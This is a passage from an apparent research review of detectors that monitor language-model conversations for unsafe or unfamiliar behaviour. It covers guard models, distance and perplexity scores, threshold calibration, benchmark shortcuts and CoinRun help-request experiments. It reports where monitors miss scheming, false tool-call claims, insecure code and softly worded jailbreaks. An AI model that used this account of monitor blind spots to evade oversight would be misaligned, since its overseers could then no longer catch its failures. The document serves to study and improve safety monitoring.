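Adding both detectors raises average recall on held-out failures by about 8 points. Jailbreaks account for 43% of the improvement, while recall on the two tool-call sets and insecure code stays below 3%.

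Feng and colleagues also tried taking the highest score from an ensemble of five guard models. The ensemble averaged 29.5% on the held-out sets, slightly worse than a single guard. An ensemble helps only if its members disagree about unfamiliar conversations, and these models' scores were highly correlated. Taking the maximum also gives each safe conversation five chances to get a high score, which raises the threshold.

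Different kinds of monitor can have the same weakness. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested four guard models and three monitors that read activations, using 344 harmful requests that a model refused when they were blunt but answered when they were worded more softly. At a 1% false positive rate, the best single monitor missed 153 of them. Flagging a request when either of two monitors flagged it cut the misses to 108 for the best pair, but raised the false positive rate to 1.8%. At that rate, the best single monitor missed only 116. When each pair was held to a combined false positive rate of 1%, no pair using this rule did better than the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' scores helped for only one of the 21 pairs.

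For another method in MOOD, Feng and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to rate conversations from 0 (extreme violation) to 100 (fully compliant) against written rules. The models occasionally gave safe conversations very low ratings, so keeping false positives to 1% required an extreme threshold. For five of the six base models, recall was 0% on every test set, including familiar unsafe conversations. Ties may be the reason, because if more than 1% of safe conversations get the worst possible rating, any threshold that flags that rating will exceed the 1% limit.

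### Why some failures go unnoticed

The guard flagged 0.6% of the missing-tools conversations and none of the insecure code, so it flagged these failures less often than ordinary safe conversations (1%).

Perplexity helps little with tool calls because the few improbable tokens are diluted by many ordinary ones. When Feng and colleagues examined individual tokens, they found many improbable ones in a sycophantic reply full of extravagant praise, but very few in a conversation with a false tool call. Insecure code may also escape detection because most of its tokens are ordinary programming syntax.

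The paper examines the distance score by plotting hidden states from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard. The sycophantic and controlling conversations lay near the line formed by familiar conversations, while the tool-call conversations and insecure code were far from it. The paper reports that the Mahalanobis detector helped most with the sets furthest from the line.

This is true only of relative gains. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain. In percentage points, the largest gains were for jailbreaks (22.2) and scheming (18.6), followed by sycophancy (6.5) and controlling (6.2). Neither tool-call set gained more than 3 points. So a group of conversations can look clearly separate on a plot and still score below the alarm threshold. The weighted sum may be partly responsible, since a confident guard can cancel a large distance, as in the invented example.

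### Larger models and broader training

The averages below cover the seven held-out sets, again calculated from the paper's figures.

| Base model | Guard alone | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 27.0% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.1% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 25.1% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
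| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 35.9% | 33.3% |

Feng and colleagues emphasise that the smallest Qwen model with both detectors matches or beats a guard 20 times its size. The table supports this, but the margin is only 1.4 points and the perplexity detector requires a second fine-tuned model. This does not hold for Gemma, where the smallest model with both detectors reaches 27.4% and the largest guard alone reaches 32.9%.

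Adding detectors to a strong guard doesn't guarantee a large gain. On Gemma 2 27B, both detectors together add only 0.4 points. Recall is almost the same as the guard's on every test set, which suggests that the rule chose a very small λ. The researchers suspect that this model was poorly trained because they used the same training settings for every model size.

Another option is to train the guard on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues held out each of the seven test sets in turn, added the other six to the Gemma 2 9B guard's training data, and measured recall on the held-out set. Recall averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both OOD detectors.

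Part of this is explained by similarity between test sets; for example, training on one kind of tool-call deception helps with the other. To account for this, the researchers also trained six guards for each test set, each with one of the other sets added to its training data, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. The six guards caught 58.4% of scheming conversations and the single broadly trained guard caught 81.6%, but the two approaches were close on most other sets. The researchers conclude that diversity itself helps with only some failures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to broad training, because six guards that each have a 1% false positive rate could together flag up to 6% of safe conversations.

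OOD detectors did better than broader training on jailbreaks (70.0% against 61.2%) but far worse on scheming and tool-call deception. A developer who has examples of several kinds of failure should probably train on them first, then test whether adding an OOD detector still helps.

### What 20 Swahili examples can prove

The Mahalanobis detector raises far more alarms about language than about deception. Combined with the guard, it flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations but few of the conversations with missing tools. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the reference set cut the Swahili rate to 7.6%.

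Adding so few examples can have a large effect because they are so far from the rest. Suppose 10,000 reference conversations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie at 100. Their squared distance is 10,000. Adding 20 of them raises the variance in that direction to about 21, which cuts their squared distance to about 480. The squared distance of harmful Swahili conversations at the same point falls by the same amount, though MOOD doesn't test this. It also falls by about the same amount for any conversation at −100, even one that has nothing to do with Swahili.

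We can't tell from the repair how the detector will treat the next harmless shift. Hidden states for Amharic text or a new file format may differ from the reference set in a direction that the Swahili examples don't cover. The first users' messages would then trigger false alarms until someone reviewed them and added them to the reference set.

A false alarm does little harm if it only sends a message to a reviewer, but much more if it blocks the reply. Even after the repair, the false positive rate on Swahili was more than seven times the 1% target. A more informative test would be to collect many harmless shifts, repair the detector for some of them, and count false alarms on the rest.

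The same problem occurs with images. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examined JailDAM, a detector that learns to reconstruct features of harmless inputs and flags inputs whose features it reconstructs poorly. When JailDAM was trained on general images, its scores for harmless medical images overlapped almost completely with its scores for malicious inputs.

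### Updating the guard automatically

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, update the guard instead of the reference set. Their guard is a small GPT-2 classifier with 137 million parameters, and the system works as follows:

1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance from a new prompt to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt, and keep the smaller distance.
2. Flag the prompt if this distance exceeds the 99th percentile of distances in the training data.
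3. Use each flagged prompt to update the guard, changing only a small set of added parameters.

The detector flagged about 95% of 1,050 prompts that used ten kinds of jailbreak. Its precision of 96.8% implies about 33 false alarms on 954 familiar prompts, a false positive rate of 3.5%, although the threshold allowed only 1% on the training data. Detection was helped by training on 17,176 other jailbreak prompts as examples of unfamiliar input.

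Yang and colleagues then fed flagged prompts to the guard one at a time. The guard reached its best recall on new prompts of the same attack type after a median of two updates, though some attacks took up to 38. Attacks written in Zulu or encoded in Base64 were among the slowest to learn. After the updates, the guard's median F1 on familiar prompts was 85%, compared with 80% for the much larger LlamaGuard-8B after similar updates.

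Every unfamiliar prompt in these tests was an attack, so treating a flagged prompt as unsafe was always right. The procedure updates the guard on flagged prompts without human review. If harmless Swahili messages arrived, it could train the guard to block Swahili. Updating on harmful Zulu prompts carries a similar risk, which a test on familiar English prompts would not reveal. A system that automatically adds flagged messages to its reference set would instead learn to accept attacks. Flagged messages need reliable labels before either kind of update.

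### Thresholds that fail on new traffic

A 1% false positive rate applies only to data like that used to set the threshold. MOOD sets its threshold using 2,160 safe conversations, about 22 of which score above it. Even for new conversations of the same kind, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.5% because of sampling error.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a general limit on this error. If a team sets a threshold for a false positive rate *q* using *m* independent safe examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate is no higher than

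*q* + √(log(2/δ) / 2*m*)

With 200 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 9.6 percentage points. The bound is conservative, but it holds for any distribution of scores if new safe inputs come from the same source as the examples. Like Gao's thresholds, it limits only false alarms.

Real traffic often breaks the condition about sources. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied those thresholds to prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's hidden states with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. On Llama 2, it flagged 23.6% of the harmless user prompts. The bound would allow at most 14.6%, which is the 5% target plus a margin of 9.6 points, so the small sample is unlikely to explain all of the excess. On three other models,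 the rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%.

MTK also caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on Llama 2 at that threshold, but this figure is misleading because nearly a quarter of harmless prompts triggered an alarm. Setting thresholds on real user prompts brought the false positive rate closer to the target and showed that the detectors missed many attacks of certain types, in some cases despite a high AUROC. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that changing the reference examples to catch one type of attack could reduce recall on others. A team that updates its reference set should therefore reset the threshold and recheck each type of failure.

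A strict alarm threshold can still raise many false alarms when the inputs change, and it can miss more of the cases it should catch. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a strict threshold for monitoring agents raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. When the task templates and source formats changed, it flagged 7.8% of the first model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the second's. For the first model, the stricter threshold also cut the number of cases detected from 11 of 19 to one.

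### One million conversations

Even an accurate threshold can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 contain a failure of the kinds in MOOD. With both OOD detectors, recall is 39.2% and the false positive rate is 1%, so:

- The system catches 100 × 0.392, or about 39 failures.
- It raises 999,900 × 0.01, or 9,999 false alarms.

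Only one alarm in 257 is correct. If a person takes two minutes to check each alarm, checking all of them takes about 335 hours, or more than eight hours per failure caught. The guard alone would catch about 31 failures with the same number of false alarms, so the OOD detectors add eight. But if all the failures were false claims about tools, the full system would catch about one.

The estimate also assumes that all safe traffic resembles the reference set. Suppose 20,000 of the conversations are harmless and in Swahili. The guard with both detectors flagged 97.8% of such conversations in MOOD. At that rate, these conversations would produce 19,560 false alarms, bringing the total to about 29,000.

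For half of all alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.004%. MOOD can't measure a rate that low, because one conversation out of 2,160 is 0.05%. The detectors also help less at stricter thresholds. In the paper's averages, which include familiar unsafe conversations, the two detectors together added 6.1 points at a false positive rate of 2% but only 1.8 points at 0.5%.

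A service can handle more false alarms if the first response to a flag is cheap, such as a check by a larger model. If that model sent people 90% of the flagged failures and 5% of the false alarms, they would review about 35 failures and 500 false alarms. But the larger model can't recover the 61 failures that the detector missed.

### Comparing a new score with cheap baselines

A score that performs well alone may add almost nothing to a system that already has other information. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested this for hidden states, though it studied factual errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. It measured the change in AUROC when a score from the hidden states was added to a baseline that combined five kinds of information: the answer itself, its format, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation, such as token probabilities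 and agreement between repeated answers.

In the first task, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B named entries in public catalogues of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and sometimes gave catalogue numbers that don't exist. The second task used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

| Task and model | Hidden states alone | Baseline | Baseline + hidden states | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
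| Catalogue numbers, Qwen | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Catalogue numbers, Llama | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Hidden states did better on the first task than on the second, but they added much less to the baseline on the first. For Qwen, the catalogue numbers in the answer alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983, which left little room for improvement.

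A weak baseline can make a new score look far more useful than it is. When Li, Ma and Wang removed the generation signals from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, its AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.568. The gain from adding hidden states then rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the combined detector's AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.825. A baseline that seems thorough may still omit useful information. For Llama, adding the full text of the responses to the baseline reduced the gain from hidden states from 0.060 to 0.039.

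Measuring agreement takes extra compute because it requires several answers to each question. The study reports AUROC, so it doesn't show how many more errors a system would catch at a low false positive rate.

An OOD detector needs the same kind of comparison. Feng and colleagues show that MOOD's test conversations overlap substantially with the training data in length and reading level, so neither feature alone identifies the failures. But specific rules might still do well on some failures. A rule that flags every tool error would catch the "Gym Beats" conversation with almost no computation, while the guard with both OOD detectors caught 0.7% of the missing-tools set. The rule would also flag assistants that report an error honestly, so a fair comparison would hold the total number of false alarms fixed and count the failures that the OOD detector catches but the rule misses.

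## Testing detectors on open-ended prompts

Researchers usually test an OOD detector by taking familiar inputs from one dataset and unfamiliar ones from another. With open-ended prompts, this can make a detector look much better than it is. The prompts in two datasets nearly always differ in length, format, source and tone, as well as in whatever the researchers want to detect, so a detector can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

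### A detector that counts words

Suppose a developer tests a detector meant to catch harmful prompts. The familiar prompts are harmless instructions, the harmful test prompts are abusive tweets, and the detector simply gives shorter prompts higher scores.

| Source | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Explain how to prune a young apple tree in winter" (10 words) | "Explain how to open a neighbour's lock without leaving marks" (10 words) |
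| Instructions | "Write a short thank-you note to a colleague who is retiring" (11 words) | "Write an email that tricks a pensioner into sharing her password" (11 words) |
| Tweets | "my bus is late again lol" (6 words) | "ur whole family is trash lol" (6 words) |
| Tweets | "cannot wait for tonight's match" (5 words) | "shut up you worthless idiot" (5 words) |

The usual test compares the harmless instructions with the abusive tweets, and its AUROC is 1.0 because both tweets are shorter than both instructions. On all eight prompts, the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. A detector that flags anything under eight words flags the harmless tweets along with the abusive ones and misses both harmful instructions.

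Real detectors are less crude, but the embeddings and hidden states they use also reflect length, format and tone. A complex detector can therefore use the same shortcut without anyone noticing.

### Holding out whole sources

*When Benchmarks Lie* measures the effect of this shortcut on linear probes. Its benchmark combines 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 prompts. Merging two small or similar sets leaves 17, of which six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. For those 11 datasets, knowing the source is enough to know the label. A linear classifier identified the correct source dataset 89% of the time from the final-layer hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 6% for guessing.

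The study compares ordinary cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random, with a stricter test that holds out each dataset in turn.

| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Some of the drop may come from pooling the results, because each held-out dataset is scored by a different probe and the scores may not be on the same scale. But the probes also did worse within single datasets. On one that is half malicious and half harmless, accuracy fell from 94.5% on familiar data to 69.1% when the whole dataset was new.

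Results also varied widely around the averages. At the default threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe flagged 0.4% of the harmless instructions in Dolly but 17.4% of ordinary emails from Enron. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in tool results, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another.

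One remedy the study tested was to remove the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identify the dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points overall, with a 21-point rise on a set of malicious emails and a 34-point fall on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones. Six other standard remedies changed accuracy by at most one point.

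Distance scores have the same problem. The study also tested a detector that labels a prompt by its Mahalanobis distance to the average malicious prompt and the average harmless one. Its accuracy on held-out datasets was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for the probe. It flagged fewer of the Enron emails (7.3%) than the probe did, but caught only 34% of the malicious emails, while the probe caught 71%.

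### The typical set of safe prompts

In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) report much better results for a detector that learns only from safe prompts. They argue that safe prompts, however varied, occupy a concentrated region of embedding space, and that harmful prompts fall outside it because they have to deviate from normal language to exploit a model's weaknesses. They call this region the typical set, as in Nalisnick and colleagues' test.

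To support the first claim, they show that 10,000 embeddings of instructions lie in a thin shell around their mean, much as they would under a high-dimensional Gaussian. But embeddings of abusive text might well form a shell of their own. The second claim is plausible for jailbreaks made of strange strings, but less plausible for the email to the pensioner, which asks for something harmful in normal language.

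Their method, T3, works as follows:

1. Three text encoders each turn a prompt into one vector. The encoders are Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2.
2. For each encoder, draw a ball around every reference prompt that reaches its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the reference set.
3. Draw a ball around every test prompt that reaches its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts.
4. Compute the four features below for each encoder, which gives 12 numbers per prompt.
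5. Fit a model of these numbers to safe prompts only, and give a high OOD score to prompts whose numbers are improbable.

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the test prompt lies inside any reference ball |
| Density | How many reference balls contain the test prompt, after scaling |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside the test prompt's ball |
| Coverage | Whether the test prompt's ball contains any reference prompt |

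"Precision" and "recall" here describe positions in embedding space, not the detector's error rates. For the last step, Ganguly and colleagues compare a mixture of Gaussians with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the safe examples.

The main reference set has about 40,000 prompts. Ganguly and colleagues list three sources in the main text, the Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant instruction collections, but add a fourth, HH-RLHF, in the appendix. The discrepancy matters because they also say that the supposedly safe replies in HH-RLHF contain a lot of toxic language.

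### High scores on toxic text, lower on harmful requests

Besides AUROC, the paper reports what it describes as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. The numbers instead fit the share of harmful prompts missed when 95% of safe ones pass. For example, in a test with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, the figure is 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. The table uses the second definition and shows the results for the one-class version.

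| Test prompts | AUROC | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments and hate speech, six sets | 0.963–0.994 | 2–19% |
| Harmful requests and jailbreaks, six sets | 0.580–0.958 | 17–88% |
| Policy violations in five specialised domains | 0.962–0.998 | 0.4–15% |

The domains are code, cybersecurity, education, human resources and social media. In a separate test on toxic prompts in 14 languages, AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 for every language.

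T3's lead on toxic text is smaller than the paper claims. The paper reports a 37-fold improvement over the best existing detector on OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, by comparing T3's 2.0% with 75.2% for the guard model DuoGuard. But the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored 51.7% in the paper's own table, and it did slightly better than T3 on news comments.

The better version of T3 had the highest AUROC on only two of the six sets of harmful requests. On BeaverTails, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.85 for DuoGuard. So T3 did best on texts that look least like instructions, and usually did worse when the harmful prompts were requests, as most of the reference prompts are.

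### Does T3 detect harm or the source?

In most of these tests, the harmful prompts come from a benchmark and the safe ones from the instruction collections. The hate speech test, for example, compares hateful tweets with harmless instructions but includes no harmless tweets, so it has the same gap as the word-counting example. Several of the toxicity benchmarks also contain harmless posts, which would be easy to add as a check.

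In three other tests, Ganguly and colleagues use safe prompts that should be harder to distinguish from harmful ones.

OR-Bench contains harmful prompts and safe prompts that models often refuse. Ganguly and colleagues used 3,500 of the safe prompts as the reference set, then tested T3 on 1,500 other safe prompts and 600 harmful ones. The one-class version of T3 had an AUROC of 0.93 and missed 25% of the harmful prompts, while Llama Guard missed 15%. T3 can therefore make finer distinctions when its reference set includes safe prompts like these. The paper presents the 25% as a measure of unnecessary refusals, but on the reading above it is a miss rate. The test also doesn't show how many of these safe prompts T3 would flag with its general reference set.

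**HH-RLHF** pairs replies that human raters preferred with replies they rejected. Both come from the same source, and every method scored about 0.5. This fits the suspicion that T3 relies on differences between sources, but the evidence is weak because raters may reject a harmless reply just for being unhelpful.

HILL is a jailbreak that rewrites harmful requests as questions from a curious student. With 1,250 Dolly prompts as the reference set, T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 and missed two of the 46 attacks. All 46 attacks come from one rewriting method, so T3 may have detected only their shared style. The result would be more convincing if the test had included real questions from students.

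### Scores that depend on the batch

Two of T3's four features depend on which other prompts are in the test. Suppose the embeddings have one coordinate, *k* is 1, the reference prompts lie at the integers from 0 to 10, and a new prompt lies at 12.

- If another test prompt lies at 12.5, the new prompt's ball has a radius of 0.5 and contains no reference prompts. Its recall and coverage are both 0.
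- If the other test prompts lie at 3, 6 and 9, the ball has a radius of 3 and contains the reference prompt at 10. Coverage is now 1, and recall is 1/11.

The same prompt therefore looks unfamiliar next to a similar prompt and more familiar among ordinary ones.

This could inflate benchmark results, because prompts from one source tend to be close together. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the average similarity of text embeddings was 0.635 within a dataset and 0.545 between datasets. A few hundred harmful prompts from the same benchmark would have small balls, making them easier to flag than a single harmful prompt in ordinary traffic, which would have a larger ball and might be missed. A group of harmless prompts from a new source would also have small balls and might trigger false alarms. Ganguly and colleagues don't say whether they scored the safe and harmful prompts together, so the size of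 the effect is unknown.

One of their experiments left out these two features and used only precision and density, which depend only on the prompt and the reference set. AUROC on four benchmarks was between 0.95 and 0.97, and the detector missed 21% to 35% of harmful prompts. With all four features, it missed no more than 1.6%. Most of T3's advantage at a strict threshold thus comes from the features that compare test prompts with each other.

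The recall feature also depends on batch size. Its expected value for ordinary prompts is *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of test prompts. With *k* = 5, this is 0.00025 for 20,000 prompts but 0.16 for 32. A detector fitted to large sets could therefore misjudge ordinary prompts in small batches unless it adjusts for batch size. When Ganguly and colleagues ran T3 on batches of 32 requests while a language model was generating text, it slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%. They did not measure its accuracy in that setting.

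### Why results on language conflict

Three tests of detectors on multilingual prompts gave mixed results, but the tests differ in almost every respect. T3's scores barely changed between languages. Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector flagged almost all harmless Swahili conversations. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the Llama probe caught only about half of the jailbreaks in a held-out multilingual set.

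| | Ganguly and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | *When Benchmarks Lie* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the vectors | Three text encoders | Guard model | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Data behind the score | 30,000 OpenAssistant prompts | Safe conversations | Malicious and harmless prompts from other datasets |
| Foreign-language prompts | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful |
| Threshold | None (AUROC) | 1% false positives on familiar data | Probe output of 0.5 |
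| Result | AUROC of about 0.98 | 98.4% flagged | 55.8% caught |

The first two results are compatible. A detector that gave every foreign-language prompt a high score would do very well in the first test and very badly in the second. The appendix to *Trust the Typical* lists only harmful prompts for each language, so the test can't show whether T3 would also flag harmless ones.

T3's AUROC was just as high in English as in other languages, so language probably doesn't fully explain its scores. In every language, the test prompts came from a different source than the reference prompts, which could explain why the results were steady across languages. Ganguly and colleagues' explanation, that harmful text leaves the same trace in every language, also fits the data.

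The encoder and reference set could also affect the results. BGE-M3 is a multilingual encoder, so it may place a harmless question in German close to the same question in English. A guard model fine-tuned mainly on English is less likely to do so. Ganguly and colleagues describe their reference data as English, but OpenAssistant contains conversations in many languages, and they mention no language filter in the appendix. If some reference prompts were in German or Spanish, the test is weaker evidence of transfer from English.

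The probe in *When Benchmarks Lie* learned to separate malicious from harmless prompts, so an unfamiliar language won't necessarily raise its score. Its recall also depends on the threshold of 0.5, which was a poor fit for some datasets. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to translate the same set of harmless and harmful prompts into each language and run every detector on the translations.

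### A test procedure

**1. The test should hold out whole sources.** These should include harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and closely related datasets should be held out together. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the probe caught 71% of direct harmful requests when one of two similar datasets was held out of training, but only 45% when both were. Duplicates should also be removed, since about 10% of the prompts in that benchmark had an exact copy in another dataset.

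**2. Matching surface features.** Ideally, each source supplies both harmless and harmful prompts. If it can't, the two groups should at least be similar in length, format, language and tone. A detector that only counts words is a useful baseline. Training a classifier to identify each prompt's source also helps, because if it succeeds easily, the detector may be using the same clues.

**3. A test should include several kinds of benign novelty.** These might be harmless prompts in a new language, in an unfamiliar file format, on a specialised subject and in the casual style of social media.

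4. **The threshold should be fixed before testing**, along with the encoder, the layer and the number of neighbours. If scores depend on the batch, the test batches should have the same size and mix of prompts as the batches in actual use.

**5. Report each shift separately.** The invented results below show why.

| Shift | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| New source, same language and style | 2% | 60% |
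| Swahili | 90% | 95% |
| Social media posts | 40% | 45% |
| Requests in JSON | 1% | 5% |

The detector's average recall is 51%. Recall is highest on Swahili because the detector flags nearly every Swahili prompt, harmful or not. It flags almost nothing in JSON. It separates harmful prompts from harmless ones well only in the first row.

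## Testing whether detectors respond to goal-relevant shifts

A detector that handles new languages and formats well may still miss the shifts that lead to goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. These goal-relevant shifts separate the intended goal from a proxy that matched it in training, and they can be tiny compared with a harmless change of language.

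### Novelty and conflict

Suppose a London company trains a scheduling assistant to find times when everyone can attend a meeting. In the training data, people always block out times when they are busy. The assistant can therefore do equally well by following the proxy of booking the first slot that is empty in every calendar.

| | Goal and proxy agree | Goal and proxy conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A colleague asks for a meeting. The first empty slot is Tuesday at 10 a.m., and everyone can attend. | The request is the same, but one attendee has written that she is at the dentist on Tuesday morning and forgot to block out the time. |
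| **Novel input** | The request arrives in Swahili. Everyone can attend on Tuesday at 10 a.m. | For the first time, an attendee lives in San Francisco. His calendar is empty on Tuesday at 10 a.m. London time, when it is 2 a.m. for him. |

The company wants an alarm only for the cases in the right-hand column. A detector that responds to novelty raises an alarm for the cases in the bottom row instead, so it catches the San Francisco case, misses the dentist case and stops a harmless request in Swahili.

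"Familiar" here means that the input would look ordinary to a typical detector. Strictly speaking, the dentist case is new too, because every appointment in the training data was on the calendar. But the message, the calendar and the request are each unremarkable. If training had often included this combination, the assistant would have booked bad times and been corrected, which might have removed the proxy.

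Developers can sometimes add such conflicts to the training data. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls them "proxy-distinguishing" situations. It finds that goal misgeneralization is less of a problem when an adversary keeps choosing training levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible reward. A little variety was enough in CoinRun, where the coin is normally at the right-hand end of every training level. When Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to reach it wherever it was. A detector is most useful for conflicts that are missing from the training data.

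### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent could avoid this failure by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Train a "weak" agent on ordinary CoinRun levels.
2. Train an "expert" agent on levels where the coin is in a random place.
3. Run the weak agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins.
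4. Compute a score at every step. If it crosses a threshold, the expert chooses the action for that step.

In each run, the agent earns 10 points if it reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. The cost of a supervisor's time varies between applications, so the researchers did not set a penalty for asking for help. Instead, they compared methods that asked for help on the same share of steps.

The first five scores measured how uncertain the weak agent was about its next action. One used the probability of the most likely action, and another used the probability of the action the agent chose. Two more used the logits of those actions, the raw values that the network converts into probabilities. The fifth was entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many actions.

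All five improved on playing without help, and they did about equally well. But the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, even though the coin's position was what had changed from training.

The scores also seem to have barely responded to the moved coin. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds for requesting help at percentiles of the scores from ordinary levels. A threshold that would trigger a request on 20% of training steps also triggered one on close to 20% of test steps, and other percentiles matched about as closely. If the agent had been much less certain on the new levels, it would have asked for help more often there. The comparison is only approximate, because the expert's help also changed which situations the agent reached.

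The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, the method that maps familiar data close to a single point. One version used the raw game image, and the other used the weak agent's latent representation, the vector in the second-to-last layer of its network. The latent version clearly beat the action scores, but the raw version beat them only slightly. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the raw version's advantage was small because the coin takes up too few pixels compared with the background, ground and monsters.

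An agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, whatever was on the screen, did significantly better than agents that used the action scores and about as well as one that used Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests also come early in the level, before the agent has made a mistake.

An invented example shows how much timing can matter. Suppose a level takes 100 steps, and the agent needs help at some point in steps 40 to 49 to get the coin. If it asks at random on 10% of steps, it has a 65% chance of asking at least once in that period. If it instead saves all ten requests for the wall, which it reaches after step 49, it will ask too late to get the coin.

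The latent version of Deep SVDD also triggered requests throughout the level, but the researchers found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin. Its advantage over the action scores may therefore come from triggering requests earlier rather than from detecting that the coin had moved.

### Does the agent represent the coin?

To see how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies on the test levels, each of which decided at every step whether the weak agent or the expert should act. Developers could not train a real detector this way, because they would not have the test levels in advance.

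| What the policy reads | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when the coin is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's latent representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both policies did far better than every other method, and even outperformed the expert playing alone. The first consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The second tended to ask near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether and how far to jump. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so this worked well even without any information about the coin.

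Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's internal state does not represent the coin. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The second policy had found a strategy that worked without the coin, so information about the coin would have helped it little, even if the latent vector contained some. It also asked for help about twice as often when the coin was absent, which might reflect either where the ledges were or information about the coin in the vector. Training a probe to predict the coin's position from the latent vector would be a more direct test. Another probe could check whether earlier layers contain information that the second-to-last layer has lost.

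### The follow-up experiment

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which was under submission at the time. In the new experiment, the expert, now called a mentor, takes control for the rest of the level after a request for help.

The two best methods were simple. With MaxProb, the agent requests help when its highest action probability is too low, and with Heuristic, it requests help with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated methods, including Deep SVDD and an ensemble, did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to request help.

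The names make the two experiments harder to compare, because Heuristic in the follow-up works much like the random baseline of 2024, while "Random" now refers to deciding at the start of the level. Plaut explains Heuristic's success by saying that an agent that has worked on a task for a while without solving it should probably ask for help. Heuristic doesn't measure time, but a longer level gives the agent more chances to ask. With a probability of 0.5% per step, the agent would ask in 22% of 50-step levels and 92% of 500-step levels. An agent stuck at the wall would usually get help, while one that quickly found the coin would usually finish without asking.

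MaxProb did worse than random requests at every step in 2024 but about as well in the follow-up. The follow-up's longer handover is a likely reason. A request made at the wall comes late, but a mentor who plays the rest of the level can still go back for the coin.

Plaut acknowledges that late help works only because reaching the wall does no harm, and suggests a version of CoinRun in which the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal. The benefit of any method was also limited, since the scale on Plaut's plot runs only from about 8.2 to 9.6 points out of 10. This range suggests that the agent reached the coin in most levels even without help, perhaps by running into it on the way to the wall.

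### How a representation can hide a shift

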